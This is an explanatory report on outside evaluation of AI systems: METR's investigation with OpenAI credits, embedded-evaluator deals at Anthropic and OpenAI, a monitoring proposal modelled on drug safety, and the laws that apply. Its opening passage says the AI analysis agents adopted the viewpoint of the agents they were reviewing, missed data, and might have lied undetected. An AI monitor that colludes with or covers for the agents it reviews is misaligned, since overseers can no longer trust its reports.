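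Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents once overlooked a large amount of data, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had lied. In six days, METR used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

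METR took no payment apart from those credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work, but METR says the report mentions all the important redactions. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. The admission shows that an evaluator can depend on companies for future invitations even if it doesn't charge them.

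### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September, executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

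Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this arrangement. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose earlier in development. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but METR's experience supports the point about access.

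Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team is isolated from METR's other staff. This should help protect Anthropic's secrets, but it probably also makes it harder to compare Anthropic with other companies.

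Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

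METR's team has the deepest access Anthropic has given an outsider. It can study how Anthropic trains its models and makes decisions, but it can't see customer data. Protecting customers' privacy is a good reason for this restriction. However, the team can't search real customers' sessions for an attack divided across them or follow one person's growing dependence, and many of the failures that show only across many sessions leave their evidence in that data.

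On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less.

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, this matters for embedded evaluation, because interviews are one of the main things evaluators gain from access to a company's offices.

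### A proposal modelled on drug safety

Companies can withdraw voluntary access, so Williams and Scurrell propose permanent outside bodies whose powers are settled before a product is released. They base the proposal on how medicines are monitored. Regulators and manufacturers keep looking for side effects after a drug goes on sale because trials are too small and too short to reveal them all.

The proposal has three parts. Simulated users, some imitating children and old people, would test live products continuously. Experts such as child psychologists and specialists in ageing would investigate anything suspicious. The outside body would monitor real use and compare each age group with its own normal pattern. A sudden rise in conversation length might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers.

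The body would report serious findings to the company and to regulators. One grave case could trigger a report even if many minor ones did not. To keep evaluators independent, Williams and Scurrell want formal accreditation, a ban on conflicts of interest and a legal duty to report, but they leave open who would pay.

Nobody has tested this design, which was published in October 2026. The paper acknowledges that it would be hard to separate harm caused by AI from other influences on a person's life, and that its measures of vulnerability need validation. It also warns that companies could capture the evaluators, and that audits can become a routine that produces documents without making anyone safer. Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a pill stays the same from one year to the next, while the bank's assistant can change several times in a month. An outside body would therefore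 need version records as well as reports of harm.

### What the law requires

None of the five existing laws and codes discussed here requires a company to have an outside organisation evaluate a live application continuously. Some require continuing work, and others involve outsiders.

| Measure | Continuous work | Outside party |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Required | Not required |
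| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Required of companies that sign | Required in most cases, but not continuously |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not required, since audits are periodic | Required from 2028 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Not required | Voluntary certification |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Not required | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether a person should get credit. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the act's requirements. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, so a bank that builds its own credit system can be one. An assistant that only explains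 fees and blocks cards would probably fall outside the article.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the AI Act, including credit assessment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. A European bank therefore has no duty under Article 72 in December 2026, even for a system that decides on loans.

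The code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, not the applications that banks build on them. Signing it is voluntary, but is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the act. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release, which they can do themselves, and to give enough independent evaluators free access to the models. They also promise to have outsiders evaluate each model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

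Illinois's SB 315 instead relies on outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. An audit can show whether a developer followed its own safety rules over a period, but it could miss a fault that appears and disappears between two visits. Anthropic's three serving faults of 2025, for example, each lasted only a few weeks.

Two California bills from 2025 would mainly help create a supply of outside reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and a certificate would give the developer some protection in court. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on their conduct. Neither bill would require developers to get an outside review, because certification under SB 813 would be voluntary and AB 1405 would bind only auditors.

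Legal coverage is also weakest for harms that build up slowly. Brundage and colleagues compared the coverage of four kinds of risk, including "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. They judge that the EU code covers these phenomena only partly, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the most capable models, don't cover them at all.

The bank therefore has to get continuous outside evaluation through a contract. The contract should let the outside firm draw its own random samples, test the logs for missing sessions, and publish its findings, noting anything the bank removed. It should also fix the fee for several years so the bank can't cut it after a bad report.
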